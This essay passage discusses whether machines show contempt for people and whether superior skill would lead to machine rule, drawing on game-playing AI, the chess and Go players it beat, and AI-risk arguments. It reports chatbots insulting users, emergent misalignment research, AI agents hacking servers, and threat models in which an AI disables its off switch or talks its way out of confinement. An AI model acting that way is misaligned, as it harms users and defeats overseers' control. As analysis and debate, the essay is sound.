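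Agent Smith, a program that polices a simulated world in *The Matrix* (1999), fits the philosophers' account of contempt much better. He tells a prisoner that mammals reach a balance with their surroundings, whereas humans spread like a virus until they have used everything up. He is judging humans against a standard and condemning the whole species for failing to meet it. He also can't stand the smell of people, fears that it has infected him, and wants to get away. His fear of infection is closer to disgust, since in Bell's account people who feel disgust see its object as contaminated rather than low in rank, but Smith clearly feels contempt as well.

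Ellison and the makers of *The Matrix* had to give these characters more than intelligence. AM has a grievance against humanity, and Smith has a sense of smell that makes people disgusting to him. Neither trait follows from being better than people at anything.

The idea that machines will keep people as pets is milder, and it is often attributed to two pioneers of the field. Shannon's version usually appears as a single quotation, as in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, where he imagines a time when people will be to robots what dogs are to humans and adds, "I'm rooting for the machines."

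In Liversidge's interview, Shannon's two remarks answer different questions. Liversidge first asked whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon said no, he was rooting for machines and always had been. Several questions later, Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and then compared people's future relation to robots with that of dogs to humans. The two remarks had become one quotation by March 2001, days after Shannon's death, when Fehlinger (2001) passed it on to a mailing list in *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine*.

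The combined version makes Shannon seem to look forward to humanity's demotion, but in the interview he was cheering for chess computers and talking about friendship. The magazine *Omni* printed a slightly different version of the interview in August 1987, so its editors may have joined the remarks before anyone on the internet did. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, based on a visit in 1989, reports that he thought machines could think but doubted that they "would take over".

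Marvin Minsky's remark about computers keeping people as pets is darker in its original setting. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quotes him on what might happen if computers ran a country's economy or its nuclear defences. Minsky says people might never get control back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him differently, as saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". It gives no source for this quotation, which it places next to a prediction he made in 1967.

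Minsky was talking about domination. Darrach writes on the previous page that there need be "no question of computer malice", only of a machine getting around the restraints its makers had put on it. The comparison with pets doesn't imply scorn either. Owners decide what their dogs eat and whether they breed, and many owners adore them. Nobody holds a dog to an ideal for persons, so it does not fall short of one. Samuel Butler made the same comparison in 1863 and expected the machines to treat people well.

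### What the losers felt

Champions who lost to machines described strong feelings of their own. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that during the first game of the 1996 match he could feel, and even smell, a new kind of intelligence across the table. Deep Blue had given up a pawn in a way that looked to him like human judgement. He later learned that it had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. After the last game in 1997 he said, "I lost my fighting spirit." He explained that he was afraid when he saw something well beyond his understanding, but he did not say that the machine looked down on him.

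Lee Se-dol lost his third game to AlphaGo in March 2016, and with it the match. He began his press conference by apologizing for disappointing so many people. He said he had felt powerless, and insisted that the defeat was his own and not humanity's. After his second game against AlphaGo the following year, Ke Jie said he had thought he was close to winning at one point, though AlphaGo might have evaluated the position differently. He said his heart had been pounding and that the excitement may have led him into bad moves. He wept during the third game.

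These are signs of shame as much as of fear. Mason regards shame as the counterpart of contempt, the fitting way for a contemptible person to feel about himself. Someone who is ashamed may easily imagine that others despise him, especially his opponent. But losing at Go to a stronger player isn't a fault of character, so the shame was undeserved. Lee was apologizing to humans, and the heir who taunted Ke online was also human.

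An accident can also look like aggression. In July 2022, at a tournament in Moscow, a robot arm playing chess against a seven-year-old boy closed on his finger and broke it. Adults needed several seconds to free him. The president of the Moscow chess federation said the boy had moved before the robot had finished its turn. The boy kept playing in the tournament with his hand in a cast.

Some reports described the accident as an attack, and *The Guardian* said the robot was "apparently unsettled" by the boy's quick replies. The arm was built to grip whatever stood on a square, and probably couldn't distinguish a finger from a pawn. One official blamed the child for breaking the safety rules, but that explanation isn't entirely satisfactory either. Seven-year-olds are impatient, and whoever let the robot play them should have made sure it stopped when it touched a hand. Calling the accident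 an attack draws attention away from that failure.

### Chatbots that insult people

Chatbots are the hardest case because they produce contemptuous words that nobody wrote in advance. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. The chatbot compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and told him he had an ugly face and bad teeth. It told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited conversations to five exchanges.

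A later case was closer to contempt as Mason and Bell define it. In November 2024, a student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of old age. After many ordinary answers, he received a message calling him a waste of time and resources and a burden on society, and asking him to die. Its wording expressed both a judgment that he was worthless as a person and a wish for him to be gone. Google called the message nonsensical and said it broke the company's rules.

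The case for imitation starts with the text a language model is trained on, which includes countless insults and many stories about computers that turn on people. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, which can change during a conversation. That fits Sydney, which produced declarations of love and insults in the same week. It also fits what happened in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler. The company blamed a change that had made Grok follow instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. As with the Carnegie Mellon robot, a small change by the developers was enough to alter the apparent attitude.

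The argument that a chatbot can hold people in contempt doesn't require it to have feelings. Many philosophers think an attitude is defined by what it does. On this view, contempt is any inner state that makes its owner rank people low, speak of them accordingly and treat them worse across many situations. These philosophers would say that a model with such a state has contempt for people, however it acquired the state. An actor playing a villain has attitudes of his own apart from the role, but a chatbot may have no separate self with different attitudes.

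In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects. About a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a class on security. So the original training had apparently changed something more general than the model's coding habits.

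OpenAI's researchers then examined the internal activity of models trained in similar ways and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening it made the hostile answers more or less common. In ordinary text, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Both sides can cite this result. The model does seem to be drawing on characters it has read about, but it is also in a state that shapes its answers on many subjects, which is part of what an attitude does.

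The case for contempt is weakest on persistence. Contempt in Mason's sense is a settled way of regarding a particular person. Nothing led up to Gemini's message, and the same model was answering other people's homework questions politely at the time. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports patterns in one of the company's Claude models that correspond to emotions such as desperation and influence its behaviour. These patterns mostly followed the emotion relevant to the passage the model was processing or writing, and did not track a lasting mood. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users could carry a low opinion of someone from one conversation to the next, so this obstacle may not be permanent.

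Nobody knows whether these states feel like anything to the model. Asking it helps little, because its training text is full of people describing their feelings, and developers also train models in how to talk about their own. Examining a model's internal workings gives better evidence of what drives its behaviour, but a model, like a novelist, needs some representation of contempt just to write a convincing Agent Smith. Researchers have no agreed test for distinguishing representing the emotion from having it, so for Mason, who requires contempt to be felt, the question remains open for chatbots. People who define attitudes by their function could settle it by experiment. To establish contempt, they would have to show that a model ranks the same person low, for the same reason, over a long period and without a prompt that invites it.

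## What became of chess and Go players after their defeat

Chess and Go players were among the first skilled people whom machines surpassed in their own specialty. Enough time has passed to see who still plays, who gets paid, who decides what good play is and who left. Garry Kasparov was still the top-rated chess player in the world when he retired in 2005, almost eight years after he lost to Deep Blue. Lee Se-dol gave up professional Go in November 2019, less than four years after he lost to AlphaGo, and named AI as a reason.

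### Chess with engines everywhere

More people appear to play chess now than in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess website, reported 100 million members in December 2022 and about twice as many in 2025. These are registered accounts, many of them abandoned, and the growth owes a lot to the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. The figures show that engines didn't end interest in chess, but they don't show that engines made it popular.

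People also still prefer to watch humans play. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, a 2026 essay by a Go teacher, puts the online audience for the yearly Computer Chess Championship at no more than a few hundred at a time, although the engines play far better than any human. The 2024 world championship match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren in Singapore had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Broadcasts of such matches usually show an engine's evaluation as a bar beside the board, which lets even beginners spot a grandmaster's blunder before the grandmaster notices it.

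Engines displaced some of the people who helped players prepare. *The technological drama of AI* (Minocher, 2024) quotes interviews that chess grandmasters gave to the American Go Association about the change. One said that he might once have had seven or eight fellow players helping him prepare for his games, but that he no longer needs them because a computer can do the analysis.

For some years it seemed that people would keep a place at the top of chess by working with engines. Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which both players consult a computer during the game. In 1998 he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in this form, a month after beating him 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and engines, and two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a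 good method of working with the computer had mattered more than skill at chess.

That advantage shrank as the engines improved. A human partner adds something only when he overrules the engine and is right, and once the engine is hundreds of rating points stronger than he is, most of his corrections will be mistakes. An early sign of this came in 2014, when Nakamura lost to Stockfish despite having an older engine's help in two of the games. It is hard to say when the teams lost their lead, because they had few serious tournaments. In correspondence chess, where the international federation lets players consult engines, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

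The greatest harm to chess has been suspicion of cheating. A free program on a phone plays better than the world champion, so an unexpected win can look suspicious. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen lost to a nineteen-year-old American at a tournament in St Louis, withdrew the next day and later accused him of cheating. The American admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger, but denied cheating in person, and sued. When the parties settled in 2023, Chess.com repeated that it had found no conclusive evidence of cheating in his in-person games. After Carlsen withdrew, the organisers tightened their searches of players and delayed the broadcast by fifteen minutes so that an accomplice could not send moves in time.

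Players can still change the rules of the game. In 2025 Carlsen helped launch a tour in which every game begins from a shuffled starting position, partly because engines had turned so much of the opening in ordinary chess into memorization.

### Who still plays Go

Some people in South Korea predicted that Go professionals would lose their authority and that the game might disappear. Dong-Ilbo's *바둑 기보 대신, 엔비디아 칩 가득… “큰그림은 아직 인간 몫”* (2026), part of a Korean newspaper's series for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match, gives the Korea Baduk Association's estimates of how many Koreans can play. The number fell by 4 per cent, from about 9.2 million in 2015 to 8.83 million in 2023. These estimates include people who learned Go as children but haven't played in thirty years, so a collapse in the number of new players would barely show yet.

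The best players can still earn a good living. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, a free program that professionals use for training. He started each game with a handicap of two stones on the board, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the other two. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he received 150 million won for appearing and 50 million for each win, 250 million in all (about $168,000), and a car.

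Most experts had thought that even one win would be a success for Shin Jin-seo. Lantz reports in *Go lives* that FineArt, a Chinese program, usually wins about 90 per cent of casual fast games against professionals given two stones. A player with a one-in-ten chance in each game would win at least two out of three less than 3 per cent of the time. Months of preparation, slower games and a large fee probably improved Shin's chances. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

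### Did the players get better?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first sixty moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose its own best move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality of the human's decision is then

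100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both rates in per cent. If KataGo's move would leave the player with a 52 per cent chance and the player's own move leaves 49, the decision scores 97.

The scores hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, which surprised the researchers, and then rose clearly. The average gain for familiar moves was about 0.6 percentage points. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, and thirty such gains add up to 18 points. By KataGo's estimate, a professional of 2021 playing an equally talented one from before AlphaGo would have about a 68 per cent chance of winning at move 60. This estimate assumes that both sides play like KataGo from then on, so a human would win less often than it suggests.

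Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their data. After 2016 this new move tended to come earlier. New moves also improved by about 1.11 points, more than familiar ones did. They had been about 0.61 points worse than familiar moves before AlphaGo, and were only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

The study doesn't establish whether novelty caused any of the improvement, or what share was due to it. The definition allows only one new move per game, or about one move in sixty, so the new moves themselves account directly for about 3 per cent of the average gain. For novelty to explain more, new moves would have to lead to better moves later in the game.

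There is better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Minocher describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers that compared South Korean professionals doing military service, who had no access to Go programs, with those who had access. Only the players with access improved, and they did so after open-source programs let them see how a machine assessed each possible move, not when they could see only AlphaGo's moves.

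Critics accept that openings have changed, but deny that players understand Go better. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data show AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The Go teacher's essay, apparently by the same person, adds that all the improvement comes before move 60, while players can still repeat memorised moves, and none comes in the decisive fights later. Shin and colleagues did not study those later moves.

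They did test for memorisation, though. Quality also rose among the roughly 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had diverged from every earlier game, and the researchers argue that nobody could have memorised the right answer to a position that had never occurred. But a new position on the whole board can contain a familiar one in a corner, which weakens their argument. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in his second game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo followed a standard AI-style sequence for more than fifty moves without an error, by the end of which a quarter of the board was settled.

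Professionals probably learned something beyond sequences, but how much of it carries over into the later part of the game is unclear. Jang (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that Lee considers today's best player, Shin Jin-seo, far ahead of him and described the difference between them as that between heaven and earth. Lee may have been generous, and Shin might have been exceptional in any period.

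### An engine of their own

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so at first players could study only the games it chose to publish. Minocher followed their reactions from 2016 to 2020 through the American Go Association's newsletters and 837 posts on r/baduk, an online forum. When AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui became public, an editorial in *Nature* predicted that people would have to take intuitive machines on faith. Players on the forum were more practical. One asked what AlphaGo could do for the game, and others hoped it would analyse endgames, set problems and show amateurs their mistakes.

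They got these things from a program that volunteers built. In October 2017 Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, worked out what it would take to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, a later version that had learned without human games. DeepMind's version had played 29 million games against itself. Pascutto's own hardware needed 9.3 seconds for a move, compared with DeepMind's 0.4. At about 200 moves a game, playing that many games would have taken him roughly 1,700 years. He asked for help, and volunteers ran the program on their own computers. By the time the project ended in February 2021, the program had played more than 21 million games against itself. Leela Zero, as it was called, was free for anyone to use, and professionals used it to explain AlphaGo's moves.

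Minocher sees this as a group of people taking back some control over a technology that arrived without their consent. That is fair, but Leela Zero followed a method that DeepMind had published, so the volunteers depended on the company's willingness to explain its work. Also, r/baduk is mainly an English-speaking forum of amateurs, who had no livelihood to lose.

### What Go lost

Lee Sedol explained his retirement to the Yonhap news agency in 2019. Techyes' *Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible* (2019) quotes him as saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2020 he made a slightly weaker claim on television, saying that AlphaGo had influenced his decision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean professionals' association, so AI may not have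 been the only reason he retired.

Losing to AlphaGo was plainly a large loss for Lee Sedol. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that losing had in a sense meant "my entire world was collapsing". He had regarded Go as an art and an expression of his character. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, wrote more cheerfully about players using AlphaGo to look for new ideas, but Google published that article. He is now a special professor at a South Korean science university. Jo (2026), in *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*, reports that he gave business leaders that warning at a meeting in July 2026.

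Lee left because being the best human player no longer meant what it once had to him. Nobody dismissed him, and no machine took his place in a tournament. Other leading players, including Ke Jie, kept playing.

Professional Go players lost authority as teachers. Korean pupils used to think the best way to study was to play a professional and review the game with him. Segye Ilbo's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부* describes how engines ended this. Players have largely dropped the old standard openings, and a long-established study group for professionals has lost its purpose because its members now study alone with a program. Ryu Dong-wan, whose school in Seoul trains about thirty hopefuls aged 11 to 19, worries that pupils who always have the answer at hand may stop thinking for themselves. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* he also stresses the manners that pupils once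 learned from a master along with the moves. Some teachers probably lost income as well, since a free program now does part of what they charged for, but neither report gives figures. Ambitious parents still pay for schools like Ryu's.

Many people also complain that everyone now plays alike. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says that professionals replicate AI moves instead of developing a style, and that Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choice more than 37 per cent of the time. That percentage is poor evidence of copying. In the data of Shin and colleagues, about 40 per cent of professional moves matched KataGo's, and most of those games took place before KataGo existed. (Their figure covers only the first sixty moves, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

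The study's measure of novelty is even evidence against the complaint. If everyone copied the same new opening, only the first game to use it would count as new, and later games would look more conventional. But players were departing from all earlier games sooner, at least until 2021. Kim Ji-seok, a professional with more than a thousand wins, told Dong-A Ilbo that openings had become more varied. However, a slightly different order of moves also counts as new, and a player can have more openings to choose from while having less say in which ones are good. In the newspaper column *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기*, Kim recalls that a professional without a style of his own once could not hold up his head even when he won, but counting new moves can't show whether that ideal has survived.

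Online Go has a cheating problem too, even among players with nothing to gain. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* describes an online school whose practice league had no prizes or ratings. Its author, a teacher who helped run the school, estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and a tenth did so habitually. Those who confessed mostly said that they had got stuck on a difficult move and glanced at the program already running on their other screen. They felt that they were still making their own decisions. These estimates come from one teacher at one school, but the students' explanations are believable because they are unflattering.

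### Whether deference is domination

Chess and Go players now rely on engines to judge which moves are good. South Korea's national Go team mostly studies games that programs have played against each other, and its coach told Dong-A Ilbo that these are of much higher quality than human games. Often nobody can explain why a program chose a move. But the Go program KataGo doesn't directly rule professionals, because it can't make them do anything.

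Players sometimes ignore the engines' advice. In the second game of the 2026 match, Shin Jin-seo had to choose between connecting his stones safely and cutting through a large white group. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo calculated a lower chance of winning if he fought. He saw that he had enough time on his clock, cut on move 102, and won by 4½ points. A program's percentage estimates what would happen if programs played the rest of the game. Before the third game, the evaluation gave Shin about a 99 per cent chance with two extra stones, yet he had lost the first game with the same two stones. Engines can also be wrong. In 2023 researchers showed that a person could beat KataGo in more than 90 per cent of games by luring it into a kind of position whose danger it missed but an amateur would have seen.

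A professional who never consulted an engine would fall behind, and the freedom to ignore engines may not be worth much if using it would end his career. We would say that an employer dominates a worker who can leave only by going hungry. But an employer can change the terms, single somebody out or make new demands, and an engine can do none of this. The pressure on a Go professional comes from his opponents, who use engines because he does. They might all prefer a world without engines, yet no player can give them up alone without falling behind. This is a real loss of freedom, but it comes from an arms race among the players rather than from a ruler.

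The people who supply the engines could dominate players more easily than the engines could. Hong Min-pyo, who manages the South Korean team, told Dong-A Ilbo that training professionals would become difficult if KataGo had problems or its developers stopped updating it. China has its own program. KataGo's code is public, so nobody can take the existing version away, but a company that rented out the only strong engine could set conditions that players would find hard to refuse.

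The students who let a program choose their moves come closer to abdication, the surrender of decisions that *Fortune* listed among the fears of 1964. The teacher noticed that using a program also affects how people judge others. When players suspect an opponent of cheating, they check the game with their own program, and its choices then seem natural to them, so the cheat looks innocent. The cheating, at least, was easy to reduce. Organisers of the more important online tournaments required players to sit in front of a camera, which a determined cheat could have got round but which stopped nearly all the cheating.

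### Why games may mislead about work

Chess tournaments exist so that people can compete and others can watch. Organisers forbid engines because a game between two people repeating Stockfish's moves would be pointless. An employer usually wants the invoice checked or the program written, and has no similar reason to forbid a machine that does this well enough for less money. Dong-A Ilbo draws the same contrast, describing Go as having narrowly survived a shock that other occupations are only now facing.

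The protection is strong only where the human being is part of what people pay for. This includes some work outside games, such as live music and perhaps much of teaching and nursing, but not most office work. Even within chess and Go, engines quickly took over the jobs in which people had been valued for their answers. The seven or eight players who used to help a grandmaster prepare are a better guide to what may happen in offices than the grandmaster himself, because he employed them only for their analysis.

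## The argument from superior skill to machine rule

Chess engines surpassed people without gaining any power over them. Anyone who expects more capable machines to rule therefore has to explain what would be different, and the usual explanation rests on four premises:

1. Superiority will spread from games to the skills that confer power, such as persuasion, planning, hacking and the design of weapons.
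2. People will be unable to understand and correct such machines in time.
3. The machines will have aims that make control over people useful.
4. The machines could obtain that control.

Some critics object to the argument simply because it has many steps. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of the reasons people give for doubting the danger, describe this objection as a series of ifs, any one of which could fail and prevent the catastrophe. They reply that AI already does harm. That is true, but it doesn't make any of the four premises more likely. A better reply is to multiply the probabilities. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the result is about 6 per cent, which is still an alarming chance of machine rule.

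### From games to power

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave an early reason to think that skill at games matters outside them. Noughts and crosses has a complete theory, so a player can work out the best move in every position. Chess, checkers, war and business have no complete theory that anyone can use, so players have to judge from incomplete evidence, including the record of earlier contests. Nelson could attack boldly because he had correctly judged how inexperienced the continental navies were. Wiener thought that if Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have fought a long and indecisive war. A checkers program that adjusts its weights after studying past games does something similar at an elementary level.

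Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the "pushing of the button" in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, as officers do, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there had been enough real wars to learn from.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Chess engines did not become superhuman by judging their opponents, as Nelson did. A general has no fixed rules to search and cannot fight millions of practice battles. Wiener did not expect a machine that was better at checkers to be better at everything. He ranked decisions by level, from tactics to strategy to choosing which past experience still applies, and expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, although that level would keep moving up.

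Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy collect several objections to this first premise. One is that computers won at chess through exponential growth in brute force, without general understanding. Another, from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, is that worried people confuse real advances in one aspect of AI with the enormous task of building a "sentient volitional intelligence". A third is that intelligence may be just a bundle of tricks, each good for one kind of task, so a machine that masters one is no closer to mastering another.

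Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a machine with all our tricks would be dangerous even if it were only a bundle of them. They add that larger models did not yet seem to be reaching a limit. The first answer is correct but assumes that somebody will assemble the whole bundle. Brooks asks for more than the premise needs, since a machine doesn't have to be sentient to write a persuasive message or break into a server.

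People have also announced the spread of machine skill too early. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers on the debate about superhuman AI, Eden (2016) wrote that IBM's Watson had gone from winning *Jeopardy!* to diagnosing many conditions as well as most doctors. IBM failed to turn this into a business, which suggests the claim was at least premature.

By 2026 the premise was much stronger because general language models, rather than game programs, had acquired some of the relevant skills together. In July 2026 a group of AI agents (models that operate computers on their own) broke into the production servers of a technology company. An expert told Scientific American that the method was not wholly new, but that the ability to combine several weaknesses and keep going stood out. The break-in is good evidence for one skill that confers power. But hacking is only part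 of what a ruler needs, and perhaps not the main part, because most rulers depend on large numbers of people continuing to obey them.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* over the second premise, that people will be unable to understand and correct the machines in time. Wiener's article, published in May 1960, began as a lecture in Chicago the previous December. In it he attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that machines would always remain subject to their makers, and laughed at Samuel Butler for suggesting otherwise.

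Wiener's first piece of evidence was that checkers programs had learned to beat the people who wrote them. The programs used tactics their programmers had not foreseen, and even the weight they gave to each feature of the board could be a surprise. Wiener concluded that such programs escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. A programmer who can't predict the next move has lost only some control over the game, because he can still end it by turning off the computer.

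Wiener answered that the off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. People control things through feedback. They act, see what happens and adjust. A driver who notices a wall too late hits it even though the brakes work. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because he cannot sense their position. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not understand what it was doing until long after it has finished.

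Wiener also worried that machines do exactly what people ask. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many bottles that can't be sold that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

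The size of the owner's loss depends on two things. If the factory makes P bottles a day, the owner can sell S of them, and he notices after T days, the surplus is

(P − S) × T

If a factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, and its owner takes 180 days to notice, he is left with 7.2 million unsold bottles. Noticing sooner would reduce the loss, but installing faster machinery without noticing sooner would increase it. The factory can cause this loss without having desires or outwitting anybody. Wiener concluded that before starting a machine we cannot easily interrupt, we should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

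Samuel's reply appeared in September. He says, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Malfunctions aside, nothing comes out that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel says that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

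Samuel denied that machines have a will, but Wiener's main argument did not require them to have one. Wiener compared machines to genies because the genies of folklore grant wishes literally, not because they have minds of their own. The bottle factory meets all of Samuel's conditions. It has no will, uses no magic, and has only the intention its owner gave it, yet the owner still goes bankrupt.

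Wiener was partly responsible for the misunderstanding. In the same article he warned that Butler's "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer, and compared intelligent machines with slaves. He wrote that we want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. A slave has a will, so the comparison implies that machines have one too, which Samuel denied. Readers could easily have taken the comparison as Wiener's main point.

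Four years later, Samuel told Burck why he expected people to stay in charge, and his reason is a stronger argument against Wiener. He thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent requires more understanding than the machine itself will have, so control would improve as machines became more capable.

That was reasonable when people wrote programs line by line, but machine learning has weakened it. AlphaGo's developers could not fully explain its moves, and developers of language models have to study a trained model to find out what it does. Samuel had met a small version of this problem, because his checkers program could have satisfied its learning rule without playing well.

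Samuel never changed his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for man's failings. But he also quoted an earlier paper in which Wiener had said that the danger came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from an independent will in the machine. Samuel thought this was still valid, and it is very close to the lesson of the bottle factory. The two men agreed about what could go wrong more than either seems to have noticed, though they disagreed about how much it mattered.

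Later critics have relied less on the machine's lack of will and more on people's ability to learn. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose views Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss, expects AI systems to fail in minor ways before they fail catastrophically, and people to fix the causes. The computer scientist Michael Littman compares safety work on machines that do not exist yet to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how quickly the machines will improve, and that finding a remedy may take longer than building the machine.

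Another proposal is to keep a dangerous system in a sealed computing environment. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge objected, as Eden reports, that a mind running millions of times faster than its guards would soon think of advice that sounded helpful but would also set it free. The agents that got out in July 2026 were far less clever than such a mind.

### Why a machine would want control

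Even a machine that people cannot correct in time needs some reason to control them. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues in a 2015 essay and again in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who expect machines to seek control are projecting the psychology of a dominant male onto intelligence in general. Intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, but it doesn't supply the end. In people, it comes with a taste for power because both are products of natural selection, which is a competition. An engineer designing a machine has no reason to combine them.

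The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun developed the evolutionary part of this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American. Our ancestors lived in groups where intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them leave descendants. Machines have no such history, so we should not expect them to have a drive to survive or dominate unless somebody builds it in. Zador and LeCun were more worried about what people would do with AI.

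This is a good answer to Čapek's robots, who want to be masters, and to anyone who thinks that winning at chess makes a program ambitious. But it applies only to machines that seek power for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already described another route to power in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that unless its designers are very careful, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, because it cannot win games when it is off, and will try to get into other computers, because more computing power would improve its play. Nobody has given the robot these goals, which are what Samuel called subsidiary intentions, although no programmer has checked them.

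The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that continues to exist, keeps the same goal, improves its reasoning and acquires resources. His best-known example, from 2003, is a machine with the top goal of making paperclips that starts converting the Earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He therefore separates intelligence from motivation, as Pinker does, but reaches the opposite conclusion because intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a wish to dominate.

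Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, simplified the argument to the case of a robot that fetches coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a probability q that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its average reward is 1 − q if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. If q is 0.01, the choice is between 0.99 and 1, so the robot disables the switch. The same kind of calculation explains why the margin of victory did not affect AlphaGo's choice of moves.

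In a 2019 online debate with Russell about this example, LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself after delivering the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards. In the example, the designer could subtract a penalty c for touching the switch. Disabling the switch would then be worth 1 − c, so the robot would leave it alone whenever c was larger than q.

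That works for the switch, but the robot could also lock the kitchen door or tell its owner that everything is fine, and the designer would need a penalty for each. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares the problem to tax law, where clever people with enough at stake keep finding gaps in the rules. He would rather make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose it estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows which it is and can stop the bad action, leaving the decision to the owner is worth 6, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working. This holds only as long as the machine treats its owner as having information it lacks. Russell therefore blames the fixed objective for the risk of a takeover, rather than intelligence by itself.

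Pinker's second objection is that the paperclip machine makes no sense. A system able to take over the world would surely understand that its makers did not want the world turned into paperclips, since weighing conflicting goals is part of being intelligent. This is in tension with his first objection. If intelligence doesn't give a machine wants, then understanding what people want doesn't make the machine want it too. OpenAI's boat-racing program would have kept circling for points even if it had known what a race was, because only the points affected its training.

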